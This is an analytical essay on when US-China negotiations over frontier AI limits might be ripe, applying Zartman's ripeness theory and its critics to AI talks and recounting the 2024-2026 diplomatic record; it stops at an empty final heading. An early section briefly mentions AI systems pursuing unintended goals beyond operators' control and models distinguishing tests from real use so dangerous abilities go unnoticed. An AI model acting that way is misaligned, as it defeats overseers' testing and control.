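# When international negotiations over frontier AI are ripe for agreement

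## What an AI agreement could contain, and why timing matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the development of their successors. Since 2023 governments have held international summits on these models, and the United States and China, the two leading developers, have held their own talks. So far these have produced declarations and a promised channel for reporting incidents, but no binding limit on what either country may build. Scholars have long argued about why some negotiations go further. Ripeness theory, as the political scientist I. William Zartman set it out in *Ripeness* (2000), holds that rivals negotiate seriously only once they feel stuck in a painful deadlock and believe that talks could offer a way out.

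The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, defines the frontier by what AI systems can do. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology improves. This makes a treaty harder to draft, since a text that names a particular quantity of computing power will cover a different set of systems each year.

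### Why governments might want an agreement

Misuse is the most concrete worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report drew on experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Frontier models have also found software flaws that specialists had missed for decades. Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that misuse of such a model can do catastrophic harm far from the country that trained it.

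Even when nobody intends harm, an unreliable AI system can fail badly in a hospital or a power grid. Humans might also lose control of a highly capable system, so that it pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. Testing offers limited protection because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result. A machine's error during a military confrontation could also start a fight that neither government wanted.

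Racing makes all of this worse. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the concern that governments and companies in a hurry will skimp on safety research and regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the RAND research institute, reports signs of this in the United States and China, where lawmakers appeared to be retreating from their more ambitious proposals so as not to fall behind the other country.

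A government can deal with some of these dangers alone by setting rules for its own hospitals and companies. But it cannot regulate a model that a rival trains, and if it holds back while the rival does not, it may end up weaker and hardly any safer. This is the basic case for an agreement. How strong the case looks depends on how serious a government thinks the dangers are. The World Internet Conference finds that crime, false information and failures in critical systems already do real damage, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Two governments can therefore read the same evidence and differ widely in how alarmed they are.

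### Five levels of agreement

An "AI agreement" can mean anything from a promise to meet again to a ban on building certain machines. Agreements can be divided into five levels, each of which requires more of the parties than the one before.

1. A standing dialogue. Officials meet regularly and exchange views, and owe each other nothing more. The United Nations runs a forum of this kind for many states, with a second session due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
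2. Incident notification and shared statements of principle. Governments promise to warn each other when something goes wrong, or declare together what they will and will not do, without any means of checking.
3. Common testing or safety standards. Governments settle on how developers should look for dangerous abilities in a model, or on the safeguards a model needs before release.
4. Verified limits on particular uses or capabilities. Governments rule something out, such as the wide release of a model that fails a weapons test, and each can check that the others comply.
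5. Verified limits on developing more capable systems. Governments restrict the making of stronger models in the first place.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These measures belong to levels 1 and 2. Even level 2 requires some domestic system for reporting incidents, because a government can only share news of incidents it knows about. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

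Singer compares level 3 to crash tests for cars, but admits the comparison is imperfect because a model keeps changing after release, as its developer updates it and its users discover new things it can do. The two sides could still compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before it is released to the public. They should not share their techniques for extracting sensitive data from a model.

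The big step is from level 3 to level 4, because level 4 adds verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, and assumes that a determined state might spend billions of dollars on defeating it. An agreement's subject does not determine its level. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. This agreement belongs at level 2, although it reads like a limit on how AI is used, because neither side can inspect the other's command system. A level 4 rule would look more like an example from Baker and colleagues, in which a developer may not deploy a powerful model widely until tests show how far it would ease access to weapons of mass destruction, and foreign governments can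 confirm that the developer ran the tests on the real model. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but the technical methods, which monitor the chips themselves, can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

At level 5, the usual proposal is a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that such a cap would slow progress without stopping it, since better training data and algorithms would keep improving models under the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore adds restrictions on research, though research is presumably harder to police than data centres. It favours a staged approach, with easier steps now and the full agreement when the political will exists.

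One stage does not necessarily lead to the next, though. Joining a dialogue costs a government little more than travel, so its participation reveals very little about whether it would accept a cap.

### The no-deal alternative and the zone of agreement

A party's no-deal alternative is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. (Negotiators often call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-deal alternative. If the zone is empty, even the most skilled diplomats can't produce a deal that every party wants to sign.

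Two hypothetical states, one ahead in AI and one behind, each score the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. The scores are only illustrative.

| Outcome | State ahead | State behind |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: both keep racing | 60 | 40 |
| Incident channel (level 2) | 63 | 44 |
| Common testing (level 3) | 66 | 52 |
| Cap on training (level 5) | 55 | 70 |

Both states score the incident channel and common testing above racing, so these two measures are in the zone of possible agreement. The cap is outside it because the state ahead would lose 5 points by accepting. The state behind would gladly accept the cap, since it slows a contest that this state is losing.

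Suppose an accident persuades the state ahead that racing is more dangerous than it had thought, and its score for no deal falls from 60 to 50. The cap, which that state scores at 55, is now in the zone even though its terms have not changed. The two states still have to bargain over which of the possible deals to choose, because the state ahead likes common testing best and the state behind likes the cap best.

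The scores in the table reflect each state's beliefs, so a state that wrongly thinks it is about to win will turn down deals it would have been wise to accept. The scores also assume that everyone complies. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. A leading state that expected cheating would score the cap well below 55.

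Each state beyond the first two adds a column to the table and can only remove deals from the zone of possible agreement, unless the others are willing to go ahead without it.

### Better terms or a better moment

Someone who wants an agreement can write a better row for that table, wait for the top row to change, or try to change the top row.

Zartman divides the study of negotiation along much the same line. The older school holds that success depends on the substance of the proposals. Parties settle when somebody finds a compromise, or a formula that leaves both better off. Roger Fisher and William Ury's handbook *Getting to Yes* is a well-known example of this school. A popular idea of this type for AI is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced chips and China would commit itself to stronger safety measures. Including chips gives China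 a reason to sign that a pure safety deal lacks. It also requires a larger concession from Washington, which Singer thinks Washington should refuse to make.

The other school emphasizes timing. It holds that even good terms will not produce an agreement until the parties have run out of other options and their situation has become painful. They then turn to proposals that have often been "in the air for a long time".

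The autumn of 2026 looks at first like a textbook case for the timing school. A detailed draft agreement had been public since the previous November. Martin describes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how incidents and researchers' warnings had made the risk of self-improving AI central to public debate. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, were urging the United States and China to pace development, and the American senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Yet days before Trump and Xi met, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither seemed interested.

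This is weaker evidence than it appears. A slowdown that neither side can reliably verify is also a bad set of terms, so the substance school would have predicted the same lack of interest. The two explanations differ on what has to change before a deal goes through. The timing school has the better account if the presidents eventually accept something close to the existing drafts after a fright, and the substance school does if they accept a new text that solves the verification problem in a year when little else has happened.

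Past failures are just as hard to attribute to either timing or substance. The first official American–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in 2024. By Singer's account, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. Singer argues that 2026 offered a much better chance, partly because Chinese institutions had by then begun to run their own tests for extreme risks, so the concern was no longer one-sided. That is an argument about timing, but Singer also proposes changing the substance of the talks by confining them to extreme risks.

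The timing school accepts that terms matter. Zartman claims only that substantive proposals fail until the moment is ripe, and that a ripe moment does not guarantee that anyone will find the right proposal.

### Opening, conclusion and durability

Asking whether the time is right for a deal combines three questions that can have different answers: when serious talks begin, when they produce an agreement, and whether the agreement lasts.

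Zartman says explicitly that ripeness theory addresses only the opening of negotiations, and even then the negotiations must be serious. Governments sometimes enter talks to gain time or to quiet outside pressure, with no intention of looking for a joint solution, and an observer may be unable to tell at the outset. This is a particular problem at level 1, where the agreement consists of talking, because the existence of a dialogue does not show that negotiations over limits have begun.

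Pain can bring the parties to the table, but for talks to conclude, the negotiators also have to construct what Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity, a prospective agreement whose gains are attractive enough to draw the parties in. The older school becomes relevant again here because it studies how to work out attractive terms.

In 2000, Zartman wrote that he expected settlements resting only on a painful deadlock to be unstable. His example was the 1994 cease-fire over Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought over. Full-scale war returned there in 2020. An AI agreement could also become outdated, because a limit that looks sensible now may look pointless, or far too loose, in a few years. Finke reviewed a range of arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets specific conditions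 for ending the whole arrangement. Mostly they cover how a single member can leave.

Finke suggests a fixed period of limits on AI development, after which a new organisation would specify what has to be true before development can safely go further. In extraordinary circumstances, members could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months. A member could therefore be free of the limits by the time an outsider had built the data centre it needed to catch up.

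Ripeness theory offers little help with exit clauses. It grew out of the study of violent conflicts, and researchers have tested it on cases such as Zimbabwe, Angola, Mozambique, Cyprus and the Iran-Iraq war, where the parties could see their casualties and the military stalemate. Zartman treats this dependence on conflict as a drawback. It makes preventive diplomacy look unpromising, because parties seldom feel trapped by a distant disaster, and the worst dangers an AI agreement is meant to address have not happened yet.

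## Ripeness theory and the charge that it explains only in hindsight

Ripeness theory can help a government decide whether to propose an AI agreement next month only if people can recognise a ripe moment while it is happening. Critics have complained since the 1990s that they can't, and that scholars call a moment ripe once they know how the talks turned out. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what Zartman claims, which is less than the everyday use of "ripe" suggests.

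### Zartman's five propositions

Zartman sets out the theory in numbered propositions, the first five of which concern how talks begin. Proposition 1 is that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to start, with or without a mediator. A ripe conflict may still not lead to talks, because someone has to act on the opportunity. The claim that ripeness is necessary would be wrong if rivals who did not feel stuck regularly opened serious negotiations.

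Proposition 2 defines ripeness by two perceptions. First, the parties see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that each finds painful and believes it cannot win by escalating, though the pain is not necessarily equal or felt for the same reasons. Second, they see a way out, which means they sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. They don't need to have a particular solution in mind, but each must expect the other to repay a concession with a concession, which Zartman calls "requitement".

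Under Proposition 3, a stalemate exists once both leaderships believe they are stuck, even if their evidence is weak, and not before, even if every outside expert sees a hopeless deadlock. Zartman reasons that a stalemate is a judgement about the future, and no casualty count can prove that the next offensive will fail. Strong evidence of deadlock still matters because it makes the perception more likely, but it tends to come late, after the parties have tried everything else.

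Under Proposition 4, a researcher looks for the parties' own expressions of pain, impasse and inability to bear further escalation, along with signs that they think a deal is possible. The researcher then relates these to objective evidence such as casualties and material costs. This is slightly at odds with Proposition 3, under which belief alone is enough. Presumably the researcher needs the objective evidence as a check, because politicians' statements about their own suffering can be unreliable.

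According to Proposition 5, a mediator's tactics can turn a ripe moment into negotiations. If the objective conditions for ripeness exist but the parties don't yet perceive them, a mediator can try to make them do so. In October 1995 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke and his team told the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, that the Croat-Bosniak alliance had probably conquered as much as it ever would. The conversation didn't change the military situation, but Holbrooke was trying to change what Izetbegović expected from further fighting.

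Zartman also gives catastrophe a role, though it is not part of the definition of ripeness. He compares a stalemate to a flat, endless plateau and a catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly get much worse. A disaster that has just happened, is looming, or was narrowly avoided can serve as a deadline or as a lesson in how much worse the pain could get.

The South African negotiations of 1990–94 are Zartman's main example of talks prompted by an impending catastrophe rather than present casualties. They are therefore the best precedent in the theory for negotiating over harm that is mostly in the future. But white South Africa was already hurting. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, describes township revolts, debilitating strikes and a financial crisis caused by foreign sanctions.

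### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken

Zartman claims that a mutually hurting stalemate changes the game the parties believe they are playing, from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken. The 2000 chapter makes this claim in one sentence, and *Ripeness revisited* (Zartman 2007) repeats it without adding payoffs. Assigning simple numbers to the payoffs makes it possible to check the claim.

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to stop or press on. The table gives one side's score for each combination, and the other side's scores mirror them.

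| Own choice | Rival stops | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Press on | 4 | 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Pressing on earns a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival stops, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival presses on. Both sides therefore press on and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped.

If the deadlock becomes painful, the payoff from it falls from 2 to 0. A side whose rival presses on then gets 0 by pressing on and 1 by stopping, so stopping becomes its best reply. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each would rather swerve than crash, but would most like the other to swerve.

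If the rival stops, pressing on still earns 4 against 3 for stopping, so each side has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other gives way first. With these payoffs, a side should stop if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to press on, and press on if it thinks the rival is more likely to stop. Two governments that are each confident the other will give way will both press on and earn 0.

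So the pain makes each side willing to stop but doesn't settle who stops first. A perceived way out is supposed to settle that, but Zartman's one sentence leaves out a difficulty. In Chicken, news that the rival wants to stop is also a reason to press on and take the 4. The useful belief is that the rival will stop if we do, and only if we do. Even then, each side would gain by cheating on a joint stop, which is the commitment problem.

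A stalemate has to hurt enough that it is worse than backing down. Cutting the 2 to 1.5 would have changed nothing, because pressing on together would still beat stopping alone. In the later essay, Zartman describes a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate" that the parties can tolerate. It leaves the future open and demands no risky decision, so they have little reason to look for a solution.

### Angola and Namibia, and El Salvador

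In the 1980s South Africa controlled Namibia and had troops fighting in southern Angola, where Cuban troops supported the Angolan government. Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state for Africa from 1981 to 1989, was trying to mediate a deal that linked Cuban withdrawal from Angola to South African withdrawal from Namibia, which would become independent. For years the stalemate was not bad enough to make the parties agree.

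Zartman follows the change through Crocker's memoir. In the second half of 1987 both sides escalated in southern Angola, and heavy fighting broke out in the south-east in November. In December Crocker still found the climate unfavourable. Large Cuban reinforcements arrived at the end of the year, but the position around the town of Cuito Cuanavale did not shift, and by a meeting in late January Crocker felt that the negotiation was about to change for good. In early May 1988 the Americans brought Angolan, Cuban and South African representatives to London for face-to-face talks. More fighting followed in the south-west, and it too had ended in a draw by late June. The three governments signed their agreement in December 1988.

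The London meeting took place before the clashes that, in Crocker's view, confirmed the stalemate. That order fits Proposition 3, since the leaders acted on what they expected without waiting for the fighting to confirm it. It also means that nobody can assign the ripe moment a single date. Crocker thought the stalemate both reflected and caused the political decisions.

In El Salvador, the government was fighting a left-wing guerrilla movement, the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front. A series of peace initiatives had failed. The guerrillas began reviewing their strategy in 1988, and according to Álvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, they were starting to suspect that time was not entirely on their side. In November 1989 they launched the largest offensive of the war. Their fighters entered the main cities, including the capital, but could not dislodge the government.

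Each side drew a different lesson from this. The guerrillas had hoped to spark a popular uprising, and none came. The right wing of the government and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them, let alone crush the rebels. In de Soto's account, both sides then came to believe that nobody could win by force and that the pain of continuing had become unbearable. They signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

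Both stories fit the theory, perhaps too neatly. Mediators seldom write memoirs about ripe moments that led to no agreement, and Crocker (1992) and de Soto (1999) both published after their mediations had succeeded. Both also wrote in Zartman's vocabulary, and de Soto even uses the phrase "mutually hurting stalemate".

Zartman's chapter also includes a less reassuring example, a judgement that a practitioner made on the spot. James Baker, the American secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 as Yugoslavia was breaking up. He reported to President Bush the same day that serious dialogue would have to wait until the parties felt more urgency and danger. Holbrooke later called this "a crucial misreading". The two experienced diplomats disagreed about whether the moment was ripe, and nobody can test whether a bolder approach by Baker would have worked.

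### Haass, Stedman and Pruitt revise the theory

Richard Haass, an American foreign-policy scholar who later served as envoy to Northern Ireland, proposed four conditions in *Conflicts Unending* (1990). The disputants share a perception that an accord is desirable. Their leaders are strong enough to sustain a compromise, or so weak that they cannot avoid one. There is a formula with some benefit for everyone, and a diplomatic process that everyone accepts. (Zartman's summary of the list has time pressure and suitable power relations in the first two places.)

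Zartman objects that this version loses the distinction between ripeness and resolution, and he seems right. Finding a formula that benefits everyone is a large part of the negotiators' job, so a list that includes such a formula is partly using success to explain success. As a checklist, it has one advantage over Zartman's two perceptions, because it prompts the observer to ask whether the leaders could win support for a deal at home.

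Stephen Stedman took that question further in a 1991 study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into independent Zimbabwe. He found that not every party had to perceive a hurting stalemate. Sometimes a party's foreign patron perceived it instead, and within each party the soldiers' view counted most. A new leader could see a stalemate where a predecessor, facing the same facts, had not. The catastrophe a leader feared could be a takeover by a domestic rival rather than defeat by the enemy.

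Stedman argues that all the parties may see talks as a way out because each expects to win through them, for example by winning the election that a settlement provides for. They cannot all be right, but they have given up only on winning by force, so they are more optimistic than the word "stalemate" suggests.

The most thorough revision comes from the psychologist Dean Pruitt. The original theory treats ripeness as a joint condition of the two sides that is either present or absent. Pruitt's *Whither Ripeness Theory?* replaces ripeness with readiness, which belongs to one party at a time and comes in degrees. Readiness depends on a party's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will work. Motivation grows as the party comes to think that it is not winning, or is losing, and that the costs or risks have become intolerable. Pruitt later added pressure from powerful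 third parties, because such pressure can force a party into talks it has little hope for.

Readiness theory treats readiness as a matter of degree, so an analyst can ask whether one government is readier than its rival, or readier than it was last year. Zartman's version doesn't allow these comparisons. Talks can also start small, since in Pruitt's view a party needs less readiness for an exploratory conversation than for full negotiations. But readiness theory is harder to refute. One case of serious talks without ripeness would disprove the claim that ripeness is necessary, while almost no single case could disprove the claim that more readiness makes talks more likely.

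Pruitt is also more specific about where hope comes from. It came mainly from secret, informal contacts in the cases he studied: the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the end of apartheid in South Africa, and Northern Ireland. At Oslo, Israeli academics close to their government met PLO officers in talks chaired by Norwegians. After five meetings in about four months, the Israeli government was optimistic enough to send diplomats. White South African academics and officers of the African National Congress met in England for three years before the government was ready to free political prisoners. In Northern Ireland, the British government and Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), passed messages through a chain of two intermediaries for about nine years without meeting face to face.

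Each conflict had at least one other secret channel. Hearing the same conciliatory message from separate people made it more believable and suggested that it had broad support on the other side. An extra channel also allowed contact to continue if another failed. When a reporter exposed the contacts between British intelligence and Sinn Féin, both leaderships had to drop them and put out embarrassed statements, but the longer chain continued.

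Pruitt explains the friendlier tone at Oslo and in England by what the parties needed from each other. White South African leaders believed that only the African National Congress (ANC) could calm the townships and persuade the world to lift sanctions. ANC leaders believed that they could reach majority rule only with white cooperation. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, Sinn Féin and the IRA had nothing to offer the British except an end to the attacks. This account is plausible, but Pruitt chose all three cases because they ended in a settlement, so we can't infer from them how often hopeful back channels fail to produce one.

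### Is ripeness only another name for success?

Scholars including Marieke Kleiboer and Roy Licklider have accused ripeness theory of being true by definition. In *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence*, Connolly and Doyle (2015) give the usual complaint, which is that if a peace process succeeds, the parties must have been ripe, and if it fails, they weren't.

Zartman replies that the critics have confused ripeness with its results. He defines ripeness by two perceptions, not by any outcome, so a researcher can look for it without knowing how the talks ended. This works as a defence of the definition. A conflict can be ripe without leading to talks, and talks can also begin without a stalemate, which would count against the theory. Zartman concedes a few likely examples of such talks, including the opening of the Madrid talks on the Middle East, where an attractive prospect seems to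 have motivated the parties instead of a painful stalemate.

The theory can still become circular when people apply it. Because it covers only serious negotiations, a defender could dismiss every inconvenient case as talks for show. The easiest evidence that leaders felt stuck is that they negotiated, but a historian who relies on it has assumed the conclusion.

Kleiboer prefers to speak of the parties' willingness rather than ripeness. Zartman replies that this keeps the element of perception but drops the cause. Zartman has the better argument, because saying that governments negotiate when they are willing to explains little.

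### Northern Ireland and the problem of prediction

Zartman claims only that ripeness theory identifies what must be present before productive talks can begin, not that it predicts when a ripe moment will come. The political scientist Eamonn O'Kane doubts that it can do even this. He argues that Northern Ireland had reached a military stalemate by the early 1970s, more than twenty years before the 1998 peace agreement. In his view, nobody could have recognized the moment as ripe, because outsiders have poor information about what the parties think and everyone's analysis of a conflict is highly subjective. He concludes that mediators should simply keep looking for movement in the hope of a breakthrough.

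Jonathan Tonge, Peter Shirlow and James McAuley reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former IRA members and with loyalist paramilitaries, who fought to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. They did not find a sense of stalemate a convincing explanation for why these groups entered the peace process.

Connolly and Doyle object that those interviews left out the two governments, the security forces and all the political parties. They then put the theory to a fairer test by examining three agreements, those of 1973, 1985 and 1998, using only information that was available before each one. They rated each actor separately and on a sliding scale. Their findings look roughly like this:

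| Actor | 1973 | 1985 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish government | High | High | High, and now willing to include Sinn Féin |
| Moderate Irish nationalists | High | High | High |
| British government | High, but sympathetic to the unionists | Similar, with narrow security aims | High from the mid-1990s |
| Main unionist parties | Low | Very low | Low, but with a limited veto |
| Sinn Féin | Hostile | Hostile | High, growing from about 1990 |

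The unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, were plainly opposed to sharing power before anyone signed the 1973 agreement, which collapsed within six months. The 1985 agreement survived, but it gave the Irish government only a consultative role and could not produce further progress. On this evidence O'Kane is wrong to say that the conditions of the 1990s had existed all along. There may have been a military deadlock in the 1970s, but most of the people who could block a settlement did not yet believe there was one.

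Connolly and Doyle's rule about sources is a good but incomplete answer to the charge of hindsight. They used only old newspapers, speeches and party documents, but in 2015 they knew which of these had mattered. The 1998 column also conflicts with a literal reading of Proposition 2, because the largest unionist party took part in the agreement without being ripe. Its leaders feared that London and Dublin would otherwise settle matters without them. Connolly and Doyle therefore require ripeness only of a critical mass among the key actors.

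That is reasonable, but the analyst must then also judge in advance who has a veto, and could get that wrong. In 1973 the British and Irish governments assumed that Sinn Féin was too small to wreck the deal. That assumption was never tested, because unionists wrecked the deal first.

The research service GSDRC, in its summary of Pruitt's monograph, notes that ripeness theory and readiness theory both explain past peace processes better than they predict future ones, and that both focus on conflicts between two parties.

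### Pain that hardens resistance

Pain sometimes makes a party fight harder. Zartman regards much of this as normal. People try again before they give up, and pressure makes them think worse of their opponent, which gives them another reason to resist. But the people he calls "true believers" treat suffering as proof that their cause is just.

When Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979, the United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate. On one reading that Zartman reports, pressure made Iran less willing to negotiate, because its leaders wanted the United States to admit its wrongs and saw pressure as a refusal to do so. An older explanation is that Iran gained more from holding the hostages than from releasing them until after the parliamentary election of 1980. The two explanations are hard to separate because the hostages' value to Iran and its attitude to pressure could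 both have changed in the same months.

Zartman sees the same pattern in Iraq during the confrontation over Kuwait in 1990–91. Each increase in pressure made Iraq's government willing to endure more, so the level of pressure at which it might have negotiated kept rising. Iraq is a poor test of the theory, though, because the United States was not interested in negotiating either, and the theory requires both sides to be in a hurting stalemate.

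In the earlier example, pain turned the game into Chicken by lowering the score for mutual deadlock from 2 to 0, below the 1 for stopping alone. Suppose the same pressure also makes stopping alone so humiliating that its score falls from 1 to −1. Pressing on is then the best choice again whatever the rival does, and the parties are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with deadlock now scoring 0 instead of 2. A negotiator therefore has to watch how pressure affects the score for stopping alone as well as the score for pressing on.

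This objection is more serious than the charge of tautology. Zartman admits that the theory doesn't indicate when a party will stop trying to break out and give in, and that there is no independent way to identify the cultures that breed true believers. An analyst may therefore apply the label to whoever failed to yield. His practical advice is mostly to be patient, because even true believers have to eat. Contrition sometimes works faster. It helped to resolve the *Pueblo* affair, which began when North Korea captured an American spy ship in 1968, but Zartman notes that people cite that case more often as an oddity than as a model.

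### Judging ripeness before the outcome is known

A few people have tried to judge ripeness while a conflict was still under way. PIN•Points (2015), the newsletter of a negotiation research network whose steering committee included Zartman, carried an editorial that spring on four current conflicts. The editorial judged the moment ripe for talks on Iran's nuclear programme, because sanctions were hurting Iran and the threat of a bomb worried the West. It found no stalemate between Israel and the Palestinians, and none yet in Ukraine despite Western sanctions. In Syria, it suggested, the rise of Islamic State might be producing a hurting stalemate for both the government and the older opposition.

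Negotiators concluded the Iran agreement that July. Nobody has settled the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In Syria, rebels overthrew the government by force in December 2024 without any settlement. The editorial's record looks respectable, but it is weak evidence that ripeness can be judged in advance. The Iran negotiators had already announced a preliminary deal when the editorial appeared, and a forecast that a war is not yet ripe for settlement will be right for most wars in most years. On Syria, the editors wrote only that a stalemate "may be" forming, which is hard to score.

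A better test would be to assess each party's readiness separately and then whether the pair is ripe, as Cantekin (2016) recommends in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*. Combined with Zartman's fourth proposition and the questions Connolly and Doyle put to each actor, this test gives an observer several things to look for on every side that could block a deal.

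- Leaders who used to promise victory now say that they cannot win at a bearable cost, and the known facts make this believable.
- They say, or let it be known, that the other side is ready to deal, and begin to treat its representatives as legitimate.
- They defend this new position to their own supporters, including those who dislike it.
- They are not preparing an escalation that they expect to break the deadlock.

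Changes of language are better evidence of ripeness than single statements, especially when they could hurt the speaker politically. In November 1989 the British minister for Northern Ireland, Peter Brooke, said publicly that the IRA could not be defeated militarily, and raised the possibility of talks after a ceasefire. Connolly and Doyle also show that the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht* stopped calling the Irish republic the "Free State", an insult, and eventually wrote "Irish government". By 1992 Sinn Féin's official policy gave that government a central role in any peace process. Newspaper readers could have followed the change as it happened, without knowing that it would end in an agreement.

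Such observations can answer the charge of hindsight only if the observer writes down the verdict beforehand, with a date, a list of who holds a veto and a statement of what would count as being wrong. If serious talks opened between parties the observer had judged unready, that would be a failure for the theory. A ripe verdict with no talks would not refute Proposition 1, but a long run of such cases would leave the theory with little practical value. Measuring the theory's concepts consistently across many conflicts is harder still. In a study listed among Parus Analytics' *Mediation Papers*, Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner call the concepts attractive as metaphors but question whether researchers can measure them.

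Secrecy limits any such exercise. Connolly and Doyle could not establish when Sinn Féin first thought the British government was open to talks, because the contacts were secret. The back channels that Pruitt considers the main source of optimism are also secret. An observer who relied on public statements in the spring of 1993 would have missed the Oslo talks.

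## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

Outsiders know about American–Chinese talks on AI mainly from the statements each government publishes afterwards. The two versions often differ, and a commitment that only one government reports counts for less than one that both report. Between May 2024 and November 2026 the talks produced four outcomes, none beyond level 2: an understanding on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a promised channel for reporting incidents, and an understanding on military AI that only Washington has described.

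### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At their meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

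Each government published its own summary describing a constructive exchange of views on AI risk. The Americans added that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint text and never held a second round. The Geneva talks therefore barely reached level 1, since a standing dialogue has to meet more than once.

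The talks probably stalled partly because of the mismatch Singer describes between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy experts, although Chinese officials responsible for science, industry and the internet also attended. Trade seems to have mattered at least as much. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors and electric cars, on the day of the talks. His party lost the presidential election in November, and no further meetings were scheduled when the next administration took office.

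Biden and Xi made more progress in person at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons in nearly the same words, which makes it the best-documented AI commitment between them. Even for a level 2 commitment, it required little of either country, because the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022 and China had announced no plan to let a machine launch its missiles.

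### Beijing and New York, 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and escalated a trade war with China. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, and Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May 2026. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says both sides hoped at least to stabilise the relationship, particularly on economic issues. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima reported that they had different ideas of stability, with Trump wanting China's market opened to American business and Xi wanting a predictable relationship in which Washington did not obstruct China's rise.

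The best-known results of the Beijing summit were two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Only the September 2026 texts list the AI dialogue and the incident channel as agreed, so there is little basis for saying the summit reached any of the five levels. The leaders may still have discussed AI there, or agreed privately to the talks that followed.

On 20 September the two countries' economic negotiators met in New York. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led one team and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the other. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua carried by China Daily, covers AI only in its last sentence and gives no details. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China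 on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). According to Berkowitz, Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel.

China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry meant the first within the two countries' trade consultations, since they had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Security officials and diplomats led the 2024 discussion, but tariff negotiators were responsible for AI in 2026. The New York meeting barely reached level 1, because the two sides did not formally set up a regular dialogue until the end of that week.

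### Two versions of the Washington summit

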